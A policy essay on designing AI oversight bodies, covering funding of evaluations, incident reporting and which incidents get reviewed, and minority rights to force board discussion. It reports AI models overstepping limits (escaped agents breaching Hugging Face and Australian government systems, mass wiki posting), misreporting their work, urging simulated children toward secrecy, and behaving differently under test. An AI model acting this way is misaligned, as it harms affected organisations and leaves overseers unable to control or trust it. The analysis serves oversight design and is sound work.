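In July 2026 two former government AI officials and a technology policy specialist proposed to divide control over testing among different institutions. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, were responding to Demis Hassabis's plan for a standards body. His model was the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American stockbrokers with the industry's money and under a federal agency's supervision. They would separate three functions:

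- Safety specifications, which define what "safe" and "tested" mean. No money from AI companies may pay for these.
- Testing infrastructure, the shared tools that make results comparable. Developers may fund and help build these.
- Evaluation, which organisations with a record of public-interest work would carry out. A defence research institute such as RAND might work with a civil rights group such as the Center for Democracy & Technology.

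The specifications would cover the first three steps in choosing a test: the risk, the measure and the pass mark. In a later *Lawfare Daily* interview (Klonick, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), Duffy added that evaluators shouldn't write the specifications either. For the fourth step, access, developers would sign multi-year agreements that tie their funding to access, including access to models they use only internally. At present, outside evaluators get access one release at a time, under non-disclosure agreements and at the company's discretion.

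Nguyen and colleagues don't think seats on a board are enough. Public members of FINRA's board only narrowly outnumber industry members, and Duffy points out that some public members may share the industry's interests. The closest precedent for developers paying their own evaluators is the credit-rating business before the 2008 financial crisis, when companies that issued securities paid the agencies that rated them.

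One objection is that outsiders will write poor specifications because they know too little about the models. Much of the evidence for this comes from the proposal's supporters. Tabassi says in the interview that talent and knowledge are concentrated in industry, and Nguyen says that the companies hire the competent auditors and then complain that there are none. Outsiders also can't rely on settled science. Tabassi says a regulator would have to develop its measurement tools while using them, and what it measures would keep changing. A specification written by people who don't understand how models behave under test might be easy to pass and expensive to meet.

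The objection is strongest for the second step, choosing the measure. A developer may know that its model behaves differently when it recognises a test, or that a small change in the instructions doubles its score. But nobody needs inside knowledge to decide whether a model's effects on children are worth testing or how much risk to the public is acceptable. Outsiders could name the risks and set the pass marks. Developers could comment on the measures in writing, and the specification writers could reject their advice. Nguyen and colleagues' proposal is compatible with this, since they want frontier companies to supply technical staff for the shared tools and help design the new body.

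The tools are a harder problem for the separation. In the joint exercises, Singapore's annotation guides and scoring software determined what the agreed harm categories meant in practice. If developers pay for the shared tools and their engineers build them, tests that suit the tools will cost less than other tests, even if no company money goes into the specifications. The specification writers would therefore need the right to order a tool that the developers had not planned to build, and some money of their own to pay for it.

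Neutral funding may also be hard to find. The Washington Examiner's *Trump's FINRA for AI sounds odd* argues for industry funding because members' fees can pay for evaluators and keep benchmarks current without waiting for Congress, while the government decides what becomes binding. CAISSI gets $10 million a year, according to the Associated Press, and if experts are as scarce as Esposito and Zhang believe, that won't hire many. If the government collected and distributed a compulsory levy, a company couldn't withdraw its money after a specification it disliked. But Nguyen and colleagues seem to rule this out too, since they want "no dollar generated by an AI company" to influence the process. The planners of the Standards Authority for Frontier AI face the same choice about funding.

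### One model before two bodies

The risks a body tests for can limit the conditions it places on a model's release. In a hypothetical case, two bodies review the same model, and each may attach only conditions that its own test results support. The narrow body tests for cyber and biological misuse, much like CAISI. The broad body also tests for deception and for effects on children. Both find that the model completes 12 of 40 hacking exercises with its safeguards off and 1 with them on, and that it gives no more help with biological weapons than a library would. Only the broad body finds that the model falsely claims to have made checks in 32 of 400 office tasks. It also finds that in 15 of 200 conversations with testers posing as thirteen-year-olds, the model urges them to hide the conversation from their parents.

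| Result | Conditions the narrow body can justify | Conditions the broad body can justify |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking | Safeguards stay on; only vetted customers get a version without them | The same |
| Biological weapons | None | None |
| False claims about its work | None, for lack of evidence | Customers get a log of what the model really did; no unsupervised use in hospitals until a new test |
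| Secrecy with children | None, for lack of evidence | Adults only until the developer has fixed the fault and testers have confirmed it |

A body with a narrow remit would let hospitals and children use the model, and its own evidence would justify that decision. A member who suspected that the model was bad for children could ask for another test, but the chair could rule the subject outside the remit. As Tabassi warns in her interview with Klonick and colleagues, the public would then hear that the model had passed and conclude that it was safe. Something similar could have happened with GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI held back because it didn't reliably stay within its authorisation or tell users what kind of work it had done. A review limited to cyber and biological misuse might well have found nothing wrong.

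The broad body's longer list leaves less time for each test, because four tests share the same staff and the same thirty days. Suppose the body passes a model only if it makes false claims in at most 5 percent of tasks. The model's 32 failures in 400 tasks are 8 percent, and the usual margin of error puts the true rate between about 5.5 and 11 percent, so the model clearly fails. If the body had time for only 100 tasks and found 8 failures, the range would be about 3.5 to 15 percent, and the developer could reasonably argue that its model might meet the standard.

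The results on children can be challenged on different grounds, because adults posing as thirteen-year-olds may not write like real ones. The results still justify temporarily restricting the model to adults, a limit the developer can have lifted by passing a better test, but they would be a weak basis for withholding the model from everyone.

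## Who chooses which incidents are reviewed

A test can find only the faults that someone decided to look for. Incidents may reveal others, but an oversight body learns from an incident only if someone reports it, someone selects it for review, and someone sets the scope of the inquiry widely enough to reach the cause. Suppose a developer's models enter outside systems without permission 100 times in a year. If the developer reports 30 cases and a review board has the staff for 3, the board will review 3 percent of the incidents, all chosen from those the developer reported. If the developer also waited two months to tell anyone, a board whose remit covers only how the models got out won't find out why.

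### Whether anyone reports it

In July 2026, OpenAI's escaped models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face's staff detected the intrusion, and the company disclosed it on 16 July in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) without knowing whose AI was responsible. OpenAI named its own models five days later, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI (2026) wrote that its security team had also noticed the activity, but that Hugging Face was already containing the intrusion when the two companies' teams got in touch.

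An earlier case took much longer to become public. OpenAI had given an experimental model a research question about public spending on medicines for skin conditions, and the model accessed non-public files of Services Australia, the agency responsible for the country's Medicare statistics. IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026) reports that OpenAI found no evidence of access to anyone's medical records. The company discovered the episode only when it reviewed old training and testing activity after the Hugging Face breach. It then notified the agency by emailing a public mailbox, which Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained about in News' *Australia says OpenAI agent breached government website* (2026). The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) gives most of the dates.

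| | Hugging Face | Services Australia |
|---|---|---|
| Models entered the systems | July | 18 June |
| OpenAI knew its models had done it | By 21 July | Mid-August |
| The affected organisation knew | Week of 13 July, from its own staff | 10 September, from OpenAI |
| The public knew | 16 July, from Hugging Face | 23 September, from the prime minister |

Hugging Face could see the intrusion in its own systems, so OpenAI could control only the timing of when people learned whose models were behind it. In the Australian case, OpenAI seems to have been the only party that knew, and for almost four weeks it could decide whether anyone else found out. It lost that control once it told a government that had its own reasons to make the incident public.

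OpenAI said it waited to tell the government because it wanted to give a full account (Smalley and Greig, 2026, *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization*). That may well be true, but an agency that doesn't know about a break-in can't close the security gap or save its own records of what happened. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, conceded at an Australian parliamentary inquiry in October that it was "better to inform, even with partial information", and said OpenAI would support mandatory reporting of breaches.

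OpenAI also decided what counted as an incident. Its review found activity at four Australian agencies, but it judged that the activity at the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare did not meet its criterion for disclosure because it "seemed consistent with public access". The models had downloaded apparently public statistics. According to IT-Online's account of OpenAI's statement, they had also tried and failed to get past access controls. An aviation investigator might call the failed attempts a near miss, but under OpenAI's criterion they did not require disclosure on their own.

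In another episode that summer, OpenAI's agents wrote about 17,000 posts on a dormant German wiki for software developers. Outside researchers rebuilt the deleted pages from the wiki's edit history and published their findings on 4 September, and OpenAI acknowledged the next day that it had not disclosed the episode (SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026)). Reuters reported that the company's leaders had known about it for weeks.

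OpenAI said it had treated the wiki posts as misalignment, meaning behaviour its developers did not intend, and Hugging Face as a security incident. The label makes a legal difference because OpenAI has signed the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which gives a company five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach and fifteen to report serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* (2026) points out that a wiki full of agents' messages fits none of these categories cleanly. A report under the code would in any case have gone to the EU's AI Office and national authorities, not to the public.

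On 16 September OpenAI published its own rules, *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, together with six new cases. Any employee may flag a case. Safety and alignment staff then put it on one of three tracks, as Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, describe:

1. A case that is ready for disclosure becomes public within six business days.
2. A case that needs a minor investigation becomes public within twelve.
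3. A larger investigation has no fixed deadline. This track is generally for complex cases that involve third parties.

Under these rules, an employee overruled by colleagues can take the matter to senior leadership, but no further. The framework is still an improvement on OpenAI's earlier approach. According to ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents*, the company admitted that its earlier disclosures had been "ad hoc" and that it had often waited until it could put several cases into one report. The earliest of the six cases dated from October 2025.

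The cases that outsiders most need to hear about go through the slowest track. When OpenAI published the framework, it had known about the Australian access for about a month and had emailed the agency six days earlier, yet none of the six reports covered it. OpenAI generally withholds the names of affected organisations to protect them, and lets them decide whether to go public (MeriTalk's *OpenAI Notifies Dozens of Third Parties About ‘Misaligned’ AI Model Activity*). This helps an organisation that has not yet fixed a weakness. But an organisation that is embarrassed about its security, like the developer, has an interest in keeping quiet, so the public may never hear of the case.

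By 2 October OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations and was still working through about 50 petabytes of data, which it expected to take months (The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Alerts Over 100 Organisations About Unauthorised AI Agent Activity*). Anthropic had a similar choice after its models got into the systems of at least three organisations, which it did not name. Its head of safeguards told the Australian inquiry that Anthropic would have notified the government "within a matter of days or sooner".

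### What California requires

California has made some of this reporting compulsory through SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026. Large developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2025). The report must give the date and nature of the incident. If people are in imminent danger, the developer has 24 hours (Fisher Phillips). The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation (O'Melveny).

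Which incidents are reviewed depends largely on how a reportable incident is defined. *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* gives the threshold for a catastrophic risk as death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Harm of that kind must be reported. Under the statute, theft of a model's weights or loss of control over a model must also be reported, but only if someone dies or is injured. The last reportable category is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, unless this happens in a test designed to provoke it.

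The Medicare access injured nobody and cost far less than a billion dollars, so the law probably didn't cover it unless it met the test for deception. The Hugging Face incident is harder to classify, because the models got round OpenAI's controls but it is debatable whether they deceived anyone. The developer is the first to judge whether an incident qualifies. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework includes a section on how the company detects and sorts critical incidents before reporting them externally.

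The deadline would also have helped less than it seems to, because it runs from the discovery of an incident, and OpenAI took about eight weeks to discover what had happened on 18 June. If SB 53 had applied, a report at the end of August would have been on time. In November 2026, experts convened by Governor Gavin Newsom recommended cutting the 15 days to 48 hours and widening the duty to report (CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*). In the Australian case, the shorter deadline would have brought the report forward by 13 days, while a duty to search training and test records every week could have saved most of the eight weeks. The recommendations are not yet law, and the legislature returns on 7 December (Wiblin, in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*).

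Sidley's copy of the bill also describes a mechanism for members of the public to report incidents. The office must review reports from developers but can choose whether to review those from the public. An outsider who found another wiki full of agents' posts could therefore report it but could not require the office to review it.

The incident reports the office receives are exempt from California's public records law. Officials may share them with the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies, but must first give serious weight to trade secrets and security, according to Counsel Stack's copy of the statute. From 2027 the office will publish a report about the incidents reported to it (CalMatters, 2025). Outsiders will learn something about those incidents from it, but they won't be able to tell which incidents developers didn't report.

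Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) write in *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice, that the sorting of incident information is among the early choices that will shape California's approach for years. They add that the state will need to make sure companies report enough about serious incidents. They broadly support the law's approach, which trusts developers to disclose evidence and gives public bodies the power to check it. One of the writers has since joined the Office of Emergency Services and another Anthropic, and an adviser now works at OpenAI, so their concern about thin reporting is hard to dismiss as an outsider's suspicion. The concern also matters beyond California, because New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks.

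### Whether anyone opens an inquiry

Reporting an incident doesn't guarantee an inquiry, and SB 53 doesn't create a body that must investigate. After the Medicare case, Australia's government set up a task force, and a parliamentary committee questioned OpenAI in public. A university on OpenAI's list of affected organisations can't do either of these things. Three existing bodies, none of them created for AI incidents, show what happens when officials, the law or the reviewers choose the cases.

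President Biden created the Cyber Safety Review Board by executive order in May 2021. Its members were federal officials and people from the technology industry. The order directed the board to begin with SolarWinds, a Russian operation that had used tampered software updates to get into American government agencies. When the Department of Homeland Security set the board up in February 2022, the department and the White House instead assigned it a flaw in Log4j, a free software component used worldwide. Officials said that others had already studied SolarWinds closely, and the board never reviewed it.

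Log4j was a defensible choice, since the flaw was new and attackers were already using it. But the order had explicitly specified a different first case, and the administration that issued it chose Log4j anyway. The episode shows that a written instruction means little if nobody has the right to enforce it. ProPublica argued in 2024 that a SolarWinds review would have exposed weaknesses in Microsoft's security before Chinese hackers broke into officials' Microsoft email accounts in 2023, but nobody can know because the review never took place.

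The board did review the 2023 break-in. Its deputy chair, Heather Adkins, recused herself because she worked for Google, a Microsoft competitor, and Dmitri Alperovitch of the Silverado Policy Accelerator, a think tank, took her place. The board's April 2024 report concluded that Microsoft could have prevented the intrusion and called its security culture inadequate. Industry members evidently did not stop the board from harshly criticizing a large company. But recusal protects an inquiry only after somebody has opened it, so it has no effect when officials never send the board a case.

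In January 2025 the Department of Homeland Security dismissed the members of all its advisory committees, including the Cyber Safety Review Board. The board was then investigating Salt Typhoon, a Chinese intrusion into American telephone companies, and the inquiry stopped without a report. The officials who could choose the board's cases could also end one before it was finished.

The National Transportation Safety Board has much less choice. Federal law requires it to investigate every civil aircraft accident in the United States, or have another agency do so, as well as certain railway, pipeline and shipping accidents. An aircraft accident is one in which someone is killed or seriously injured, or the aircraft is substantially damaged, between the time the first person boards for a flight and the time everyone has got off. Operators must immediately notify the board of any accident and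 of certain serious incidents, such as a fire in flight, even if nobody is hurt. The manufacturer can't keep its aircraft out of an investigation. It may take part as a party, but it has no vote on the findings.

The board can't investigate more than a thousand aircraft accidents a year in equal depth. The law lets it decide how much detail each investigation needs, so an airline crash may get months of work and a public hearing while a hard landing in a two-seater gets a short report. Because the board has a duty to investigate, much of its discretion is over how thoroughly to investigate accidents rather than which ones to investigate. The duty still improves safety, because even a short report leaves a public record in which somebody may later notice a pattern.

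A similar rule for AI might require an inquiry whenever a model enters an outside organisation's computer system without permission. Many of OpenAI's notifications in the autumn of 2026 could have met that test, though most would have needed only a short inquiry. The first filter, whether anyone notices the incident, is harder to copy from aviation. People notice when an aircraft crashes, but the Medicare access left so little trace that the agency learned of it from the developer twelve weeks later.

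Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions about posts on its social networks, picks its own cases. Users can appeal to the board after exhausting Meta's internal appeals, and Meta can also refer cases. A committee of board members looks for difficult cases that matter to many people. In 2023 users sent the board about 400,000 appeals, and it published 53 decisions. In many of these cases Meta reversed its decision as soon as the board asked about the post, so selection alone was enough to change the result.

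Meta limited which cases the board could choose. For about the first six months, users could appeal Facebook's decisions to remove posts, but not its decisions to leave them up. So whenever the board overturned a decision on a user's appeal in that period, a post went back online. Even if the members judged every case fairly, they could move the company in only one direction, like the House majority in Cox and McCubbins's example.

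| Body | Who chooses the cases | What can stay out |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber Safety Review Board | Homeland Security and the White House | Anything officials prefer not to send |
| National Transportation Safety Board | The law, for aircraft accidents; the board itself, for most road accidents | Events outside the legal definitions, unless the board takes them up |
| Meta's Oversight Board | The board, from users' appeals and Meta's referrals | Subjects that Meta left out of the board's remit |

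A legal duty to review AI incidents seems the best protection against a developer or an official who wants to avoid an inquiry. It works badly for new kinds of incident, because whoever defines which incidents must be reviewed has to foresee them, and few people in 2025 would have thought of the wiki. A review body could have both a duty to look into every case of a defined kind and a right to take up others on its own initiative. The transportation board has both, since it may also investigate accidents that are catastrophic or point to a recurring problem.

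### How far the inquiry goes

OpenAI itself set the scope of the inquiry into the Hugging Face breach. Its staff carried out the review under its Safety and Security Committee and brought in outside advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, to check their understanding of what the models had done. Two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, were to assess the models' behaviour and publish the terms and scope of their work. OpenAI did not list its own decisions about containment or when to tell the public among the subjects of the outside assessment.

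Publishing the terms lets readers see such gaps, which is more than most outside evaluators offer. But the developer still chooses the evaluator. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the companies. Newsom's experts suggested that the state consider assigning evaluators to companies instead.

Hugging Face, the affected company, was quicker to publish details than OpenAI, whose models had done the damage. Fortune (2026) compared Hugging Face's 23-page report of late July with the seven points that OpenAI added to its own statement. By then Helen Toner, a former OpenAI director who now heads a research centre at Georgetown University, had publicly called for "far more details" (Forlini, 2026, *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details*).

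How OpenAI understood the breach also affected how widely it investigated. At first it saw the breach mainly as a security problem, which an investigator can resolve by repairing the faulty software and tightening access. It later concluded that the models had resorted to misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks. That explanation gives an investigator reason to check where else models have done the same.

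The Australian case came to light through the wider search. If OpenAI had looked only at the Hugging Face break-in, Services Australia might never have heard of its own incident. A broad inquiry into one incident can get other incidents past the first filter. But the search was limited to the period since November 2025, according to Kwon, and at least one of the six cases that OpenAI published in September was older than that.

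A review body that picks its own cases may still be unable to find out what caused them. In 2021 Meta, then called Facebook, asked the Oversight Board whether it had been right to suspend Donald Trump's accounts after the attack on the US Capitol. The board asked the company 46 questions, and the company refused to answer seven of them. It would not say whether the platform's design, including its algorithms, had amplified Trump's posts, so the board ruled on the suspension without the facts it needed to judge Facebook's own part in the events.

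In *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board*, board members Yoshino and Lemos (2026) ask AI developers to consider similar independent bodies that rule on specific decisions and publish their reasons. Such a body would have funding that the company can't take back. Its members would come from around the world, serve fixed terms, and be removable only for cause. Some of its rulings would bind the company and others would be advisory, but the company would have to respond publicly to both. The body would have a defined but adaptable remit and a duty to act. It would judge the company against standards that the company can't change for convenience, such as human rights law.

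Their proposal is less specific about agenda control. Its minimum requirements don't include a right to choose cases or demand information, although both affected what their own board could achieve. If the developer writes the definition, a "defined remit" could also reproduce Facebook's early rule on appeals. An AI review body might similarly be able to rule on what a model did in one conversation but not on how the company trained it.

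Yoshino and Lemos are also arguing for their own model. Their board has been looking for work beyond Meta, but no other company had publicly shown interest when the board issued a study of ten AI models (Engadget's *The Oversight Board says leading AI models might be restricting free expression*). On 1 October 2026, the board addressed an open letter to the builders of AI, *Yes, AI Requires Independent Oversight, But We Have To Design It Right*. The two members call their board "far from perfect", but cite its more than 200 decisions and more than 300 recommendations. They say Meta has adopted about three quarters of the recommendations at least in part. The board calculated that share itself, counting minor and major recommendations equally.

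Critics of the board point out that Meta did not ask for its recommendation before Mark Zuckerberg announced in January 2025 that the company would end its fact-checking programmes and loosen its rules on posts about immigrants and LGBT people. A co-chair of the board said the changes came as a surprise. The Global Coalition for Tech Justice, a network of more than 250 campaigners and organisations, called on the members to resign together and said the board had "no real power" (Engadget's *Civil society groups urge Meta’s Oversight Board to resign in protest*). Another group of long-standing critics concluded that the experiment had failed if the board had no part, even an advisory one, in the biggest change since its founding. The board still depends on Meta for its funding.

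Meta has had to restore or remove posts on the board's orders, so the claim that the board has no power goes too far. But the critics are right that its power is limited. The board could rule on a single post under the new rules, but it could not put the rules themselves on its agenda before they took effect. It later examined Meta's plan to extend Community Notes, the user-written comments that replaced fact-checking, to other countries. The Decoder's *Meta's own supervisory body warns that Community Notes are no match* reports that the board found the system too slow and easy to manipulate, and concluded that Meta should not introduce it in some countries at all. By then Meta had already switched to Community Notes in the United States.

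## How a minority can get a safety concern heard

Even on a body with a wider remit than the Oversight Board's, some members may be unable to raise a matter their colleagues don't want to discuss. Suppose two outside evaluators and one public member of the release board suspect that a model hides its mistakes from users. They have three of the nine votes, so they can't pass a motion, and unless a rule helps them, they can't make the other six discuss the model.

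### Listing, blocking, dissenting and reporting

A minority listing right would let these three members put the model on the agenda while discussion could still affect the outcome. It differs from three other protections that people often mention with it.

| Protection | What it lets its holder do | What the majority can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Minority listing right | Make the board consider the model before release | Approve the release after the discussion |
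| Veto | Stop the release | Try to change the holder's mind |
| Right to publish dissent | Tell the public why they disagree | Refuse the discussion and approve the release |
| Whistleblower protection | Report a danger without losing their job | Ignore the report |

A body can safely give a smaller group the right to put items on the agenda, because a mistaken listing takes up only a meeting, far less harm than a mistaken veto that blocks a developer's product. A published dissent usually comes after the vote, and the dissenters may have little evidence to cite if the board never asked for the data. Whistleblower protection limits how an employer may treat someone who reports a danger, but it doesn't require anyone to examine the report.

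*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) calls for every AI developer to state publicly who can stop a decision rather than only warn about it. One of its examples is a rocket launch, where every station reports in turn and a single "no-go" holds the launch, so one person can veto it. This probably works for rockets because each station checks its own equipment against limits agreed in advance, and a delayed rocket can usually launch later. A board member who suspects a model of dishonesty rarely has an agreed limit to cite.

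### Why a few members should be able to force a discussion

Supporters of a listing right have to show that a few people sometimes see a serious danger before the rest do. The case of OpenAI's escaped models supports this less than it seems to. Engineers saw some unauthorised network traffic in May 2026 but understood its wider significance only after an audit in July, as Rosenbacke and colleagues recount from a brief by the UN's scientific panel. They saw a sign without recognising the danger, so they had no concern to list. A sceptic can also reply that most lone warnings are wrong, and that after any accident somebody turns out to have noticed a sign of it. The argument for a listing right doesn't require the few to be right most of the time, but it does require a way to sort their warnings with little effort.

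Supporters also assume that a majority may have reasons to avoid discussing a concern. Developers on the release board don't want a precedent that could delay their own models, officials may be waiting to use the model under review, and evaluators may need the developer's goodwill to get their next contract. These motives could produce five votes against a discussion without any coordination. But a majority can also have a good reason to refuse, such as having examined the same concern last month. Minorities have interests too, and a developer with a seat could put every new model from a competitor on the agenda. The board can require new evidence before anyone lists the same concern again, although someone then has to decide what counts as new.

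The last premise is that a hearing costs less than a missed danger. This is usually true, but it is the wrong comparison, because a hearing prevents harm only if the concern is real and the discussion changes the decision. Let p be the chance that the concern is real, q the chance that a hearing on a real concern changes the decision, L the harm avoided and c the cost of the hearing. The hearing is worth holding if

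p × q × L > c

With p = 0.2 and q = 0.25, one hearing in twenty averts harm, so L has to be more than twenty times c. A day's meeting easily passes this test if the model might break into hospital computers, but perhaps not if it sometimes gets dates wrong. Every hearing also takes time from some other matter, so c rises with the number of concerns.

### How many signatures

The number of signatures that a listing requires affects p, the share of hearings that deal with a real danger. Suppose each of the nine members judges a model independently. If it has a serious fault, each member spots it with a chance of 0.3. If it has none, each member still suspects one with a chance of 0.05. When one signature is enough, a real concern stays off the agenda only if all nine members miss it, and the chance of that is 0.7⁹, or about 4 percent. For a threshold of k signatures, the chance of a listing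 is the sum of

C(9, i) × sⁱ × (1 − s)⁹⁻ⁱ

over all i from k to 9. Here s is 0.3 for a real concern and 0.05 for a false one, and C(9, i) is the number of ways to pick i members out of nine.

| Signatures required | Real concerns listed | False concerns listed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96% | 37% |
| 2 | 80% | 7% |
| 3 | 54% | 0.8% |
| 4 | 27% | 0.06% |
| 5 (a majority) | 10% | Almost none |

If one signature is enough to get a hearing, a board that handles 100 models a year, 10 of them with a serious fault, will hear about 10 real concerns and 33 false ones. Requiring two signatures reduces this to 8 real and 6 false. With three, the board hears only 5 of the 10 real concerns and hardly any false ones, and under majority rule it finds only one of the 10 faults.

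The best threshold depends on how much worse it is to miss a real fault than to hold a wasted hearing. In this example, one signature is best if a miss is more than about 17 times as bad, and two are best if it is between 2 and 17 times as bad. Three make sense only if a miss is less than about twice as bad, which is unlikely for the dangers such a board exists to catch.

The table doesn't account for members who spot a fault and persuade colleagues to sign, so higher thresholds would catch more real concerns than it shows, and more false ones too. It also assumes that everyone who sees a fault will sign. If the three developers on the board never sign, a threshold of one signature still gets 88 percent of real concerns listed, but a threshold of three gets only 26 percent listed.

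The assumption of independence is the most doubtful, because all nine members probably read the same report from the developer. Suppose that when a model has a fault, the report contains traces of it only half the time. Each member has a 0.6 chance of spotting the fault if the traces are there and no chance otherwise, so each member's overall chance is still 0.3. Suppose also that one in ten reports on harmless models contains a misleading figure, which has a 0.5 chance of alarming each member. Each member's overall chance of a false alarm is still 0.05.

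| Signatures required | Real concerns listed, same report | False concerns listed, same report |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 10% |
| 3 | 49% | 9% |
| 5 | 37% | 5% |

Five members who have read the same report may have only one piece of evidence between them. Each member is as perceptive as before, but requiring one signature now puts only 50 percent of real concerns on the agenda, down from 96 percent. No threshold can do better, because half of the reports contain nothing for any member to find. Requiring more signatures also filters out fewer false alarms than before, because a misleading figure tends to alarm several members at once.

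A second source of evidence would help more than a change in the threshold. Suppose the board's two outside evaluators ran their own tests, and each had a 0.3 chance of finding a fault whatever the report contained. The board would then list 75 percent of real concerns if it required one signature, but only 54 percent if it required two, because an evaluator who found a fault that was not in the report would often be the only one to have found it. A low threshold is most valuable when some members know things that the others don't.

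### Thresholds in use

Real institutions have settled on very different numbers.

| Body | Who can act | What they can force |
|---|---|---|
| US Supreme Court | 4 of 9 justices | A hearing of the case |
| German Bundestag | A quarter of its members | A committee of inquiry |
| American research-ethics board | One reviewer | Review of a low-risk study by the full board |
| EU scientific panel | A majority of its members | Evaluation of an alert by the AI Office |

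Under the Supreme Court's customary "rule of four," four justices can bring a case before the Court, but they need a fifth vote to win it. A similar rule would catch few real faults on the release board, because everyone there relies on the developer's report. The justices are better informed because the party that lost in the lower court has a strong reason to tell them what went wrong, whereas few AI boards hear from anyone in that position.

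In Germany, the Basic Law obliges the Bundestag, the federal parliament, to set up a committee of inquiry if a quarter of its members ask for one. The majority can't change the subject of the inquiry without the applicants' consent, and a quarter of the committee's members can insist on hearing particular evidence. Without these protections, a majority could grant the inquiry and then narrow the question until it was harmless.

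A minority can be too small to meet a threshold set as a fixed fraction. After the 2013 election, the opposition held 127 of the Bundestag's 631 seats, less than the quarter needed to demand an inquiry, so the Bundestag changed its rules for that term to let 120 members demand one. If listing an item on the release board's agenda took a quarter of its members, it would require three signatures, and the two outside evaluators would need another member to sign.

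Under American rules on research with human subjects, a single reviewer may approve a low-risk study but may not reject it. If she is unwilling to approve it, the study goes to the full board and can't begin in the meantime. An AI oversight body could handle minor model updates the same way. One reviewer could clear an update within days, but if she had doubts she would have to refer it to the full body, and the developer couldn't take it to a more lenient reviewer instead.

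The EU's scientific panel needs a majority to issue a "qualified alert", its strongest power. It may send one to the AI Office if it suspects that a general-purpose AI model poses a concrete risk at EU level or meets the legal conditions for a model with systemic risk. The AI Act requires the alert to give the facts and the reasons (ai-act-law.eu). An alert can lead the European Commission to demand documents from the developer, test the model or request changes, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026).

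Members may start preparing an alert at any time, but issuing it takes a simple majority of the whole panel. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) justifies this by the possible consequences for the developer. The panel has 60 members, so 31 must agree. If each member independently had a 0.3 chance of spotting a fault, as on the release board, at least 31 would spot it in fewer than one case in a thousand, so in practice a member who sees a danger has to convince colleagues who missed it.

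Smaller groups on the panel can do less. A third of the members can authorise a request for information about a model, but only a rapporteur appointed by officials can submit it, and the AI Office may refuse it. Three members can ask for a public hearing with outside parties, but the chair decides whether to pursue it. The panel adopts its own rules of procedure, but needs the agreement of a secretariat that the AI Office helps to run. The AI Office, which receives the panel's alerts, therefore has a say in how the panel produces them.

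The panel has probably not issued an alert yet. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, from 25 November 2026, describes the panel's work without mentioning one. The panel has influenced an investigation by other means. The Commission convened a special meeting on 9 October about models escaping human control, and panel members later contributed questions to the AI Office's requests for information from OpenAI and Anthropic. These covered every case in which a model had broken out of containment, whether the EU was affected, and what the companies had changed.

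In November the AI Office also invited the members to suggest topics for future work, so a minority can evidently get a concern heard when officials want to listen. But a minority can't use the alert, which is meant for times when officials don't want to listen.

### The bird flu vote of 2012

A minority can have seats, votes and the matter on the agenda, and still feel that its concern did not get a proper hearing. This happened on the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), an expert panel that advises the US government on research that could help someone make a biological weapon. In 2011 two teams with funding from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) submitted papers on how to alter the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could spread between mammals through respiratory droplets. Ron Fouchier led one team in the Netherlands, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka led the other in Wisconsin.

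In December 2011 the board voted unanimously against publishing either paper in full. According to *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics*, it wanted the journals to leave out the details needed to repeat the experiments. It worried mainly that someone could make a weapon, and secondarily about accidents in other laboratories.

The board met again in private on 29 and 30 March 2012 to consider revised versions of both papers. This time it voted unanimously for publishing Kawaoka's paper in full and 12 to 6 for publishing Fouchier's, according to CIDRAP's *NSABB member says officials stacked deck for board's H5N1 decision*. One of the six who voted against was Michael Osterholm, who headed an infectious disease centre at the University of Minnesota.

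On 12 April Osterholm sent a six-page letter to Amy Patterson, the NIH official through whom the board reported to the government, and shared it with the other members. He wrote that NIH staff had chosen an agenda and speakers "designed to produce the outcome that occurred", and that the meeting had given a one-sided picture of the risks and benefits of publication. He also called a security briefing for the members "incomplete" and "useless", according to CityNews (2012). Someone leaked the letter, and reports such as Maher's *Bias Accusation Rattles U.S. Biosecurity Board that OK'd Mutant Flu Publications* made the complaint public.

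Patterson denied that NIH had arranged the agenda to get a particular result. In her reply, which KFF Health News' *NIH Responds To Criticism Over Handling Of Controversial Bird Flu Studies* (2012) dates to 25 April, she wrote that there was "no 'right answer'" towards which officials had tried to steer the board. CIDRAP's *NIH rejects charge it slanted the H5N1 agenda for NSABB* (2012) describes a long letter that answered him point by point. She argued that some of his claims came from misunderstandings and that he had not commented on the draft agenda when he had the chance.

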